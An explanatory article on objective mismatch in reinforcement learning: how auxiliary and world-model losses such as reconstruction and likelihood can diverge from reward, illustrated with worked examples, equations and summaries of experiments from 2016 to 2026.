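# Objective mismatch in reinforcement learning: when world-model and representation losses interfere with the reward

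## What are auxiliary losses, and why add them to a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The reward carries little information about what the agent sees, so the designers of many modern agents add a second training objective, called an auxiliary loss, such as rebuilding the camera image from a compressed code or predicting what the next image will contain. The auxiliary loss is a proxy objective. Designers optimise it in the hope of improving control performance (the return or success rate in the real environment), which is their actual goal. Researchers use the term "objective mismatch" for cases where optimising the proxy does not reliably improve control performance.

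### The problem the agent has to solve

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a block and drop it in a bin, and it sees the scene only through a camera. At each time step, the agent receives an observation o (a camera image) and sends an action a (a set of motor commands). The environment returns a single number, the reward r, and the next observation o′. The reward is 1 when the block lands in the bin and 0 at every other step. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into an action.

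The agent's goal is to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a block that lands in the bin 100 steps from now contributes about 0.37 to the return. A value function predicts the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

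The agent could wait until the end of each attempt and then record the return, but that is slow, and returns vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait. After every step it compares the current estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state, and moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference, the TD error:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

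If the gripper closes on the block and the value estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, then δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.195. The update raises the earlier state's value even though no reward has arrived. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls this bootstrapping, because the estimate moves towards a target that itself contains an estimate. The update treats that target as a constant and computes the gradient only through V(s). Holding a quantity fixed in this way is called a stop-gradient, written sg(·), and several of the losses below use it.

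A single camera image leaves out part of the state, such as the arm's speed or a block hidden behind the gripper, so agents usually take in several recent frames or keep a memory. An encoder network φ compresses this input, o, into a vector z = φ(o), called the representation or latent state. The policy and the value function then take z as input instead of the pixels.

### Why the reward is a thin signal

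A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, while the reward is a single number, which for the robot arm is zero at almost every step. End-to-end training uses only this reward to train the encoder, the value function and the policy together. The reward is also indirect feedback, because it measures how good a decision was without indicating which decision would have been best (Botteghi, Poel and Brune, 2022, *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

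Sparse rewards make the problem worse. Every reward is 0 until the arm drops its first block in the bin. If the value estimates also start near 0, so does the TD error, and hardly any gradient reaches the encoder. The encoder can process thousands of images before it learns to tell the block from the table. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* that an agent needs features that recognise the states leading to reward, but learns them slowly when rewards are rare. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) add in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* that features learned from one reward may be useful only for that task. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) raise another problem in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*: value targets keep shifting as the agent learns, so an encoder trained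 only on them has no stable objective.

*Loss is its own Reward* (2016) describes a simple test of how much of an agent's learning goes into its representation. The experimenters took a trained agent, destroyed the output layers for its policy and value estimates, and retrained the whole network. The agent recovered its policy far faster than it had first learned it, which suggests that most of the original training had gone into the layers underneath. The test is rough because those layers still retained what they had learned from the reward.

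### One encoder, two losses

Observations are plentiful even when rewards are not. Every step yields an image, an action and a next image, and a loss built from these gives the encoder a gradient on every sample. The combined objective is

L = L_RL + λ L_aux

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, typically a squared TD error plus a term that improves the policy, and λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. With several auxiliary losses, each has its own weight. The two terms update different parts of the network:

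| Part of the network | Gradient from L_RL | Gradient from λ L_aux |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and value heads | Yes | No |
| Auxiliary head, such as a decoder or predictor | No | Yes |
| Shared encoder | Yes | Yes |

Only the encoder receives both. With learning rate α, and with gradients taken with respect to the encoder's weights, its update is

φ ← φ − α (∇L_RL + λ ∇L_aux)

Setting λ = 0 reduces training to plain reinforcement learning, while at very large λ the encoder is trained almost entirely on the proxy. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, define an auxiliary task as one that exists only to drive representation learning by supplying extra gradients. The auxiliary head normally isn't used to choose actions, so a designer can delete it after training.

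The practice took hold in deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses deep neural networks) in late 2016, although Jaderberg and colleagues cite work from 1992 on learned environment models as auxiliary tasks. Their own agent, UNREAL, came out of DeepMind. It started from A3C, a method that trains a policy and a value function on many parallel copies of the environment, and added three things. Pixel control trained extra policies to change the pixels as much as possible in each cell of a grid laid over the image. Reward prediction took three recent frames and classified the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Value replay ran additional value-function updates on stored experience. The full loss was

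L_UNREAL = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_Q + λ_RP L_RP

with VR for value replay, RP for reward prediction and PC for pixel control, whose sum runs over the cells of the grid. Since the reward predictor did nothing except shape features, the team could feed it rewarding moments half of the time without biasing the policy or the value function.

They also argued that controlling pixels is closer to an agent's long-term goals than reconstructing them. In their example, a baby who wants to see more red must learn to fetch red objects or crawl towards them, while reconstructing the redness of an image requires neither skill. A month later, *Loss is its own Reward* similarly added gradients from self-supervised tasks, whose labels come from the data itself, to the policy gradient.

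### The main proxies

**Reconstruction.** A decoder D turns the representation back into an image, and the loss is the squared error over every pixel and colour channel:

L_rec = ‖D(z) − o‖²

Some versions reconstruct the next observation from z and the action. Either way, a representation with a low loss has to retain whatever accounts for many pixels, whether or not it is relevant to the reward.

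**Contrastive loss.** No decoder is necessary here. The encoder must produce similar vectors for two observations that match and dissimilar vectors for those that do not. The usual form, InfoNCE, is

L_con = −log( exp(sim(z, z⁺)) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(sim(z, zᵢ⁻)) ) )

where z⁺ represents the matching observation, each zᵢ⁻ a non-matching one, and sim is a similarity score such as a dot product. It amounts to a classification problem, picking the true match out of a line-up. What counts as a match is up to the designer. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, pair two randomly altered versions of the same frames. Stooke and colleagues pair a frame with one from slightly later in the same episode, which rewards the encoder for picking up how the scene develops over short stretches of time. Both draw the non-matching examples from the rest of the training batch.

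**Latent self-prediction.** A small transition network g predicts the encoder's own output at the next step:

L_self = ‖g(z, a) − sg(φ̄(o′))‖²

The target encoder φ̄ is a copy of φ, often a slowly moving average of its weights. An encoder can reduce the loss to zero by outputting the same vector for every image, which makes its future outputs perfectly predictable but leaves no information in the representation. Researchers call this collapse, and the stop-gradient on the target is one common guard against it. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss with TD learning, which also trains toward its own estimates but has a reward in the target to anchor them.

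**Reward prediction.** A head R estimates the immediate reward:

L_rew = (R(z, a) − r)²

Of the four losses, reward prediction is the closest to the agent's goal of maximizing reward. It resembles learning a value function with γ = 0. When rewards are sparse, as with the robot arm, a predictor that always outputs 0 is right nearly all the time. UNREAL rebalanced its samples to address this problem.

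Designers often combine these losses. For example, the encoder loss in Fujimoto and colleagues' MR.Q agent is a weighted sum of reward prediction, latent self-prediction and a term that predicts whether the episode has ended.

### Two routes from a proxy to behaviour

A proxy can influence what the arm does in two ways, which Srinivas and colleagues treat as separate but overlapping streams of research. The first is to train a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, in which the agent then plans or practises. In the second, the predictions are never used, and the loss matters only because its gradients shape the representation that the policy and value function take as input. UNREAL and CURL work in the second way.

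Planning and practising differ in when the agent runs the model. TD-MPC2, which Murphy describes, plans by searching over possible action sequences in latent space before each action. Its model is trained on latent self-prediction, reward and value losses. Dreamer practises, following an older scheme called Dyna, in which model-generated experience supplements or replaces real experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, whose policy and value networks learn from imagined trajectories of latent states with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. In the real environment, the agent follows its policy without lookahead.

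Dreamer's world-model loss is a useful template because so many later agents vary it. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, write it as a sum of three terms:

L = w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d

- Observation: L_o = −log p(o | z)
- Reward: L_r = −log p(r | z)
- Latent dynamics: L_d = KL( q(z | z₋, a₋, o) ‖ p(z | z₋, a₋) )

Here z₋ and a₋ are the previous latent state and action. Under the usual Gaussian assumption, the first two terms reduce to the squared errors of reconstruction and reward prediction. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart two probability distributions over the current latent state are: q, which the encoder gives after receiving the image, and p, which the transition model gives beforehand. Minimising it improves the transition model's forecasts and also pushes the encoder towards states that are easy to forecast. All three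 weights are typically set near 1, but the losses still differ in influence because L_o adds up an error for every pixel and channel, while L_r concerns a single number.

DreamerV3 splits the dynamics term into two parts, with the stop-gradient on opposite sides. The part that improves the forecast has weight 1, and the part that simplifies the encoder's states has weight 0.1. Either part is switched off when that part falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). DreamerV3 also adds a loss for predicting whether the episode continues. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), trains in three stages. It first trains an image compressor and a dynamics model on video and actions, then a reward model and a policy, and finally the policy again on trajectories generated by the dynamics model. It divides each loss term by a running estimate of that term's typical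 size.

Dreamer uses both routes. Imagination runs the dynamics and reward models but not the decoder, because the policy and value networks read latent states directly. Reconstruction therefore affects behaviour only by shaping the representation, and a designer can replace it. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces it with a prediction of the next continuous representation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three options within one Dreamer control framework: reconstruction, aligning the latent state with the encoder's current output, and predicting the encoder's next output. World models without reconstruction are called decoder-free. MR.Q goes further by keeping the model-based losses but dropping planning and imagined trajectories, on the hypothesis that the real benefit of these losses comes from the representation rather than the model.

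### Joint training and detached encoders

The designer must also decide whether L_RL reaches the encoder at all. In joint training it does. CURL's encoder, for instance, receives gradients from the contrastive loss and from the Q-function. In detached training a stop-gradient separates the two: the policy and value heads receive sg(z), L_RL updates only those heads, and the encoder's update shrinks to

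φ ← φ − α ∇L_aux

Latent self-prediction uses the same operation to hold the prediction target fixed, whereas here it keeps the reward-driven loss from updating the encoder.

Stooke and colleagues train their contrastive encoder in this detached way, alongside a policy that learns from the encoder's output. Ni and colleagues call methods "phased" when they alternate between training an encoder on predictions and training an agent on top of it. MR.Q updates its encoder in periodic bursts so that the input to the value and policy networks stays stable between updates, and *Beyond Isolation* (2026) does the same.

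A detached encoder can still learn something about the reward. The losses for MR.Q's encoder and DreamerV3's world model both include a reward-prediction term. In DreamerV3's published equations, the world model's loss is separate from those of the policy and value networks. The contrastive loss of Stooke and colleagues, however, takes neither rewards nor actions as input.

In joint training, the reward and proxy gradients act on the same weights, and if they point in different directions, λ largely determines which one dominates. A detached encoder avoids this conflict, but the policy can use only the information that the proxy has kept in z. If the encoder has discarded the position of the block, the reward can't restore it, because its gradient doesn't reach the encoder.

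## What is objective mismatch, and how was it shown?

Designers often train a world model separately from the policy or planner that uses it, as they do with a detached encoder. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues coined the term "objective mismatch" for the problem this separation can cause.

### Separate objectives for the model and the controller

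Lambert and colleagues wrote the problem as two optimisations that alternate over many rounds of learning.

Model: maximise over θ   Σᵢ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Controller: maximise over a_t, …, a_{t+T}   E_θ[ Σᵢ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, and the sum in the model's objective runs over recorded transitions. The controller chooses a sequence of actions up to a horizon T, and its expectation is over the states that the model predicts. The reward r appears only in the controller's objective, and the likelihood only in the model's. The controller still affects the model indirectly, because its actions determine which transitions the model trains on in the next round. Lambert and colleagues ignore that feedback for simplicity.

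The practice of fitting a model by likelihood comes from system identification, a branch of control engineering. An engineer drives the system through planned movements, fits a model to the data, and then applies the model to a task. This approach assumes that the movements cover all of the system's states and actions and that data is practically unlimited. Under those assumptions, likelihood is a sensible target because the model is accurate wherever a controller might take the system.

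Neither assumption holds in model-based reinforcement learning. The method is meant to learn from few interactions, and the agent collects its own data while trying to earn reward, so most of the data come from behavior the agent already favors. A model can fit these data well and still predict very badly what happens when the agent takes an action it has rarely tried.

### A two-model example

Suppose the state has two parts, x and b, and the reward is the next value of x. Pushing right gives x = +1 and pushing left gives x = −1. The next value of b is 0 either way. For the robot arm, x could be the position of the block and b the brightness of the wall behind it.

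| | Prediction for right (x, b) | Prediction for left (x, b) | Squared error | Action chosen | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (+1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | Right | +1 |
| Model 1 | (−1, 0) | (+1, 0) | 4 | Left | −1 |
| Model 2 | (+1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 9 | Right | +1 |

Model 1 flips the sign of x and predicts b exactly. Its error is 2² = 4 for either action. Model 2 predicts x exactly and misses b by 3, for an error of 3² = 9. A planner that takes the action with the highest predicted x chooses the wrong action with Model 1 and the right one with Model 2.

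Likelihood ranks the models in the same order as squared error. If each model outputs a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, its log-likelihood is minus half the squared error, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, this is −2 for Model 1 and −4.5 for Model 2, so a designer who selects by likelihood keeps Model 1, which fails.

A perfect model would also have led to the right choice. The conflict arises only because both models are imperfect and the loss weights an error in b as heavily as an error in x, although b has no effect on the reward. Value-aware losses weight an error by its effect on estimated value, so they would give Model 2 a perfect score here.

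### The 2020 experiments

To test how often this happens, Lambert and colleagues used PETS, a 2018 method that trains probabilistic neural networks to predict the next state and plans with them. Its planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward and samples again around them. The two simulated tasks were cartpole, in which a cart must balance a pole, and half-cheetah, in which a two-legged body must run.

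They gathered 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models and compared each model's likelihood with the planner's average reward over 10 trials with that model. They measured likelihood on three kinds of data: high-reward expert trajectories, trajectories that PETS had collected while learning, and points spread across the whole state space. On expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with considerable scatter. The relationship weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and they found no clear trend on the whole-space data.

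The choice of test data partly explains this result. A likelihood averaged over the whole state space includes many states that a competent controller never enters, so it predicts the controller's performance poorly. Testing on expert trajectories avoids this problem, but a designer normally has none before solving the task.

Another experiment tracked 50 cartpole models of each type through training. With probabilistic models trained on whole-space data, reward peaked and later fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving at epoch 500. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore have produced a worse controller than stopping at the peak reward. The models' error on PETS's own trajectories began to rise before the reward dropped, which suggests that in a simple task the right validation data could help predict the drop. Models trained only on PETS's trajectories soon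 became inaccurate elsewhere in the state space.

The most direct demonstration was an attack on a single model. The team started with a cartpole model that had a reward of 176 and a log-likelihood of 4.827. They searched for changes to its last layer, which holds only about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward, and heavily penalized any drop in likelihood. The search cut the reward to 98 over 5 trials while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the plans from the original and altered models looked similar except for a peak at one time step.

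The attack shows that a model can have a high likelihood and still lead to poor control, even when it is close to a good model. Because the attack was designed to find such a model, it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces one. The other two experiments provide some evidence about frequency, but they cover only two tasks with low-dimensional states, and the epoch-by-epoch study covers only cartpole.

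Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy. They multiplied the loss at each training point by a weight,

ω = c · exp(−d*)

where d* is the distance from that point to the nearest of 200 points on an expert trajectory and c is a constant. Errors near the expert's path then count for more. In cartpole, the weighting improved performance when the training set was small, though results varied more with larger sets. Restricting the data too tightly to the expert's path also hurt, since the controller inevitably strays a little and the model then has to predict states it has barely seen.

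Calculating the weights requires knowing in advance the optimal trajectory that the agent is supposed to find. Lambert and colleagues suggested estimating the trajectory and the weights together during learning, but left that for future work.

### The case for accuracy

There is a good theoretical reason to want an accurate model. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far a policy's return in the model can differ from its return in the real environment. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a later version that allows for data collected by a different policy:

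|J_M̂(π) − J_M(π)| ≤ (√2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)²) √ε_M + (2√2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)²) √ε_π

- J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in the real environment M, and J_M̂(π) is its expected return in the learned model M̂.
- R_max is the largest absolute reward available in one step.
- ε_M is the model's error: a limit on the KL divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits.
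- ε_π is the policy shift: a limit on the KL divergence between π and the data-collecting policy, taken at the state where they differ most.

Maximum likelihood training reduces ε_M, which tightens the bound and so limits how much return the planner can lose by relying on the model. If the model's estimate of return is off by at most B for every policy under consideration, the policy with the highest estimate falls short of the best one by at most 2B, because the model can overestimate the chosen policy by B and underestimate the best one by B.

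Because of the factor 1/(1 − γ)², the guarantee is only useful if the model is very accurate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, two returns can differ by at most 200. The ε_M term alone reaches 200 when the model's error is about 0.0002 nats per step. Above that error, the lemma guarantees nothing, even for the policy that collected the data.

Wei and colleagues also point out that a neural network of limited capacity, or of the wrong form for the problem, may keep some error in a complex environment however much data it receives. Then ε_M never reaches zero, and control depends on which errors remain. The lemma combines these errors into one number. If the true dynamics in the two-model example are also Gaussian with a variance of 1, ε_M is 2 nats for Model 1 and 4.5 for Model 2. Model 1 therefore has the better guarantee, but planning with it leads to the worse action. The lemma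 still holds, because it gives only an upper limit on the misjudgement, and that limit is far too loose here to constrain either model.

ε_π is hard to keep small because it measures the largest difference between the new policy and the data-collecting policy over all states, so a large difference in even one state makes it large. Keeping it small requires knowing the data-collecting policy in every state, but that policy keeps changing when the agent learns online and may be unknown when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Keeping ε_π small also conflicts with the usual aim of training, which is to improve on the old policy quickly. A planner adds to the problem by favouring actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

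Wei and colleagues mention another argument for model accuracy. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models, learning from one-step transitions is optimal in theory. But the agent must then plan with its full uncertainty about the model, which is generally intractable. Practical agents plan with one model or a small ensemble, so they lose the guarantee of optimality.

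### Diminishing returns from better models

In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which should improve performance greatly if model error is the main thing holding agents back. They studied value expansion, in which the agent rolls a model forward for H steps, then adds the discounted rewards to a value estimate for the last state. The agent can use the result as a target for its Q-function or as the objective for its policy. Performance usually peaked by H = 5 with both the simulator and the learned model, so accumulating model error could not explain the plateau.

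The extended version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), measured the gain from the perfect model on five continuous-control tasks. Final performance rose by at most about 20% when the model supplied the Q-function's targets, and did not improve when it supplied the policy's objective. In the second case, long rollouts often destabilised learning because the gradients exploded. Retrace, a model-free method that reuses recorded trajectories, did about as well as the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster. On four miniature Atari games, longer rollouts did not help even with perfect dynamics.

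Palenicek and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that the Q-function's estimates already matched the true returns closely on average, so rollouts had little to correct. Longer rollouts made the targets noisier, but removing the noise did not restore the gains.

These results concern only one way of using a model, value expansion. The team excluded Dyna-style methods, which train on model-generated experience as if it were real, because those clearly benefit from a perfect model. They list Dreamer as a value-expansion method but did not test it. They found that when a model is already good, its remaining errors matter little on the tasks they studied, but they caution that a poor model can still do harm.

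Planning has a similar limit. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action ends its chances of reward. With A possible actions, a horizon of n steps and m randomly sampled plans, the probability of finding a useful plan is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m

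For 10 actions and 1,000 plans, this probability is about 0.63 at a horizon of 3 and about 10⁻⁷ at a horizon of 10. At the longer horizon, the search fails because it almost never samples the right sequence, even though the model and the value function are both perfect.

The team then compared TD-MPC2, which plans with its model, and MR.Q, which learns a similar model only to shape its representation. The two models had comparable prediction errors on a suite of simulated control tasks. Adding the same planner helped TD-MPC2 on nearly every task and consistently harmed MR.Q.

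Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the value function. The planner picks the actions during data collection, while the value function trains on the actions of a separate policy network. The planner therefore relies on value estimates for actions the value function has not learned about, and some of those estimates are much too high. Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value functions corrected much of this overestimation and made planning useful across more than 50 tasks. An agent with a good model can still plan badly if its value function is wrong, so some failures that look like objective mismatch may have little to do with the model's loss.

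### Planning quality at equal prediction error

Lambert and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways at once. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, held the total prediction error nearly constant and changed only where it fell. Their environment is an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the state's 12 dimensions matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six are distractors, such as a colour and a randomly moving object.

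The team built 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, with separate noise levels for relevant and irrelevant dimensions. Two of them had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes when it used the model with all its noise on irrelevant dimensions, as often as it did with the true dynamics. It succeeded in 37% with the other model, which had most of its noise on relevant dimensions.

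Across these 48 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.32, but it was −0.98 when the team counted only error on the relevant dimensions. A perfect error measure would score −1. The experiment is a larger version of the two-model example, and its design makes a strong result likely. The planner scores predicted states with the exact value function, which takes only the relevant dimensions as input, so noise in the other dimensions cannot affect the action. That noise could have more effect on a planner with a learned value function.

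Among seven neural networks trained on recorded transitions, neither total error nor relevant error ranked the models reliably. The network with the lowest relevant error, which had been trained without the irrelevant dimensions, succeeded in only 4% of episodes because its rollouts drifted away from its training data. Another network was trained on random behaviour, which included very few key pickups. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. It therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Knowing which variables matter was not enough, because one rare event could decide the outcome.

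### Validation loss during a planning collapse

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found a modern counterpart to the 2020 epoch-by-epoch result. They trained a Dreamer-style world model on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft softly. They saved the model every 5 epochs and tested each version by planning with it in the real game. In their main run, the smoothed return peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving.

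Five of eight runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed. With one seed, the model collapsed when the team trained it on one type of graphics card but not on another. Among several runs, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return.

The researchers then looked for a way to predict collapse without playing the game. They tested 108 summary statistics computed from the models and the recorded data. After correcting for the number of statistics tested, they found that none predicted collapse better than chance. The most promising one, which tracked the error in predicted cumulative reward, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the first set of runs but close to zero in twelve new runs. An earlier version of the paper had reported a successful predictor based on a single run, but the researchers withdrew that claim.

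The models underestimated the penalty for crashing in both healthy and failing runs. The penalty is 100 points, but in 25-step predictions of recorded crashes, the models predicted only 7 to 10. Crashes are rare in the recorded data, so this error barely affects the average loss, even though a large share of the return depends on those moments. The same eight seeds produced no collapse on Reacher, a simpler arm-control task, so the frequency of collapse in LunarLander may not generalize to other environments.

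Predictive training can also improve task performance even when the resulting predictions are less accurate. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines language-model agents that receive extra training in predicting what their environment will return. When the researchers paired actions with the wrong observations, prediction accuracy fell significantly, yet the agents kept a substantial part of their improvement over agents without the extra training. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than accurate prediction, so a rise in task performance after adding a predictive loss is weak evidence that the predictions caused it.

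### Models that match every tested transition

A world model can score perfectly on test data and still fail almost completely. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies code world models, in which a language model writes the environment's rules as a program. The designer accepts the program if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions. If a random episode triggers a particular rule with probability r, N independent episodes all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. When they all miss it, a program that omits the rule still passes the test perfectly.

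In one test environment, a cart moves along a track with a small reward to the left and a larger one to the right, behind a wall. Aguilar Martín wrote a model that is exact except that it lacks the wall, and gave it to a standard planner. The planner drove the cart right in every episode, hit the wall and kept pushing. With the true dynamics, the same planner took the cart left and earned 17.77.

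| Wall position | Chance that a random episode hits the wall | Chance that 40 episodes all miss it | Return with the wall-less model | Return with the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00002 | 17.77 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 | 17.77 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 | 17.77 |

The faulty model does severe harm when the wall is near, but the test almost always detects the fault. It does nearly as much harm when the wall is farther away, and then it usually passes. A stricter error tolerance doesn't help, because the model makes no errors on the sampled transitions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a companion paper on discrete games, reports the same threshold, with expected loss near zero while the missing rule is common and rising to its maximum as the rule becomes rare.

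Aguilar Martín also had language models write the programs. On the cart and a similar pendulum task, whenever the sample included no contacts with the barrier, the models wrote a program that omitted the barrier, and it was accepted. When the sample included contacts, the GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For obstacles that occupied a region of a plane, none of the 156 attempts recovered the rule, even though the sample contained the evidence for it.

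The cart environment is designed to be hard, since the largest reward is behind the one feature that the model lacks, but it still isolates a problem that the simulation lemma captures in the term ε_π. The test data come from random behaviour, but the planner follows a very different policy, which leads directly to the place where the model is wrong.

### Fidelity relative to a set of decisions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that accuracy has no single meaning for a model used in control. They ask developers to declare a "decision contract", which lists the policies, value functions and outcomes a model is supposed to support, and to test the model against it. Their argument applies only to models presented as tools for decision-making, and they accept image quality as a proper measure for models meant to generate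 video.

Wang and colleagues showed the mismatch directly in a grid experiment. They made two models with similar total error, each with noise on a different irrelevant bit of the state, and both succeeded in 97% of episodes. They then changed the task so that one of those bits determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. The model with noise on that bit fell to 82%, although its total error was slightly lower, while the other stayed at 97%. Because neither model had changed, a score that ignored the task could not have predicted their relative performance on both tasks.

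Yu and colleagues sort existing evaluations into eight levels. The lowest levels test whether the output looks realistic and matches held-out recordings. Higher levels test whether changing an action has the correct effect, whether the model predicts rewards accurately and whether it ranks policies in the right order. The highest level tests whether using the model improves decisions. In their survey of roughly forty papers on models for control and related uses, many reported only the match to recordings and the final success of a policy. About a dozen tested whether the model ranked policies correctly.

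The survey found essentially no paper that measured exploitability, the difference between the value a model predicts for a policy optimised against it and the value the policy earns. The cart model without the wall would fail such a test, because it predicts a large reward on the right but the planner collects almost nothing. The survey relies on the metrics the team recorded in its tables, so a full audit might find some exceptions.

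Testing decisions directly can be misleading because final success depends on the planner, the value function and the training data as well as the model. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, the same planner helped one agent and harmed another whose model was about equally accurate. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting tests of action effects, rewards and policy rankings alongside final success. Real trials are also expensive, especially on robots, but after their offline predictors failed, Smolyanskiy and Shock recommended setting aside a small budget for running the planner in the real environment.

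## How can a proxy loss pull a representation away from the reward?

A planner fails when its world model is wrong about something that affects the reward. A proxy loss on a shared encoder can cause a problem before planning begins, by leaving the latent state z without information the policy and value function need. This can happen in four ways. The latent may have too little capacity to hold everything that lowers the proxy loss. The proxy loss may be so much larger than the reward-driven loss that it dominates training. The gradients of the two losses may point in opposing directions. Or the proxy may allow, or even require, the encoder to discard a feature that the value depends on. These problems often occur together but have different remedies.

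### Limited capacity

If the latent can't hold the whole image, the encoder lowers the reconstruction loss most by keeping whatever explains the most pixel variation, so it may leave out a small object such as the robot arm's block. Islam and Huber (2026) argue in *TaskSense* that this problem often doesn't show up in standard benchmarks because their backgrounds are static and the relevant objects dominate the scene.

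An early example comes from *World Models* (2018), where an image compressor was trained separately from the rest of the agent. In the shooting game Doom, it reproduced detailed brick patterns on the walls that were irrelevant to the task. In a car-racing game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles, which were relevant.

A linear example shows exactly when this happens. Suppose the observation is two numbers (b, s), where b is the brightness of the wall and s is the position of the block. They are independent with mean zero, and their variances are 9 and 1. The reward is s. The latent z is a single number, and the encoder, decoder and reward head are all linear. The loss is

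L = E[ (b̂ − b)² + (ŝ − s)² + w (r̂ − s)² ]

where hats mark predictions made from z, and w is the weight of the reward loss relative to reconstruction (1/λ in the combined objective). The scale of z is irrelevant because the decoders can undo it, so z can have a variance of 1:

z = cos θ · (b/3) + sin θ · s

At θ = 0 the latent stores only b, and at θ = 90° it stores only s. The best linear prediction from z explains 9 cos²θ of the variance of b and sin²θ of the variance of s. It also explains w sin²θ of the weighted variance of the reward. What remains is the loss:

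L(θ) = 10 + w − 9 cos²θ − (1 + w) sin²θ

Since cos²θ = 1 − sin²θ, the loss is linear in sin²θ, so its minimum is at sin²θ = 0 or sin²θ = 1. The b direction explains 9 units and the s direction explains 1 + w, so the latent stores the background until w exceeds 8.

| Reward weight w | Loss if z stores b | Loss if z stores s | What the best latent stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | Background only |
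| 7.9 | 8.9 | 9 | Background only |
| 8.1 | 9.1 | 9 | Block only |
| 20 | 21 | 9 | Block only |

At w = 7.9, nearly eight times the weight of any one reconstruction term, the latent still contains no information about the reward.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, solved the general linear version. As the weight on reconstruction grows, the best latent moves from the one that predicts the target most accurately to the one that principal component analysis gives, which keeps the directions of highest variance. The weight changes the best latent unless the strongest directions in the inputs match those in the targets, and Balestriero and LeCun never found such a match in practice.

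The discarded directions can help classify real images. A classifier trained on TinyImagenet images reduced to the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on the low-variance directions that explain only 20% reached 55%. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification agreed well even when the latent had only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. These results are for classification, and a control task that depends on a large moving body could agree better with reconstruction.

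Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives a bound that also covers nonlinear encoders. For two prediction targets Y₁ and Y₂ it reads

I(z; Y₁) + I(z; Y₂) ≤ C + I(Y₁; Y₂)

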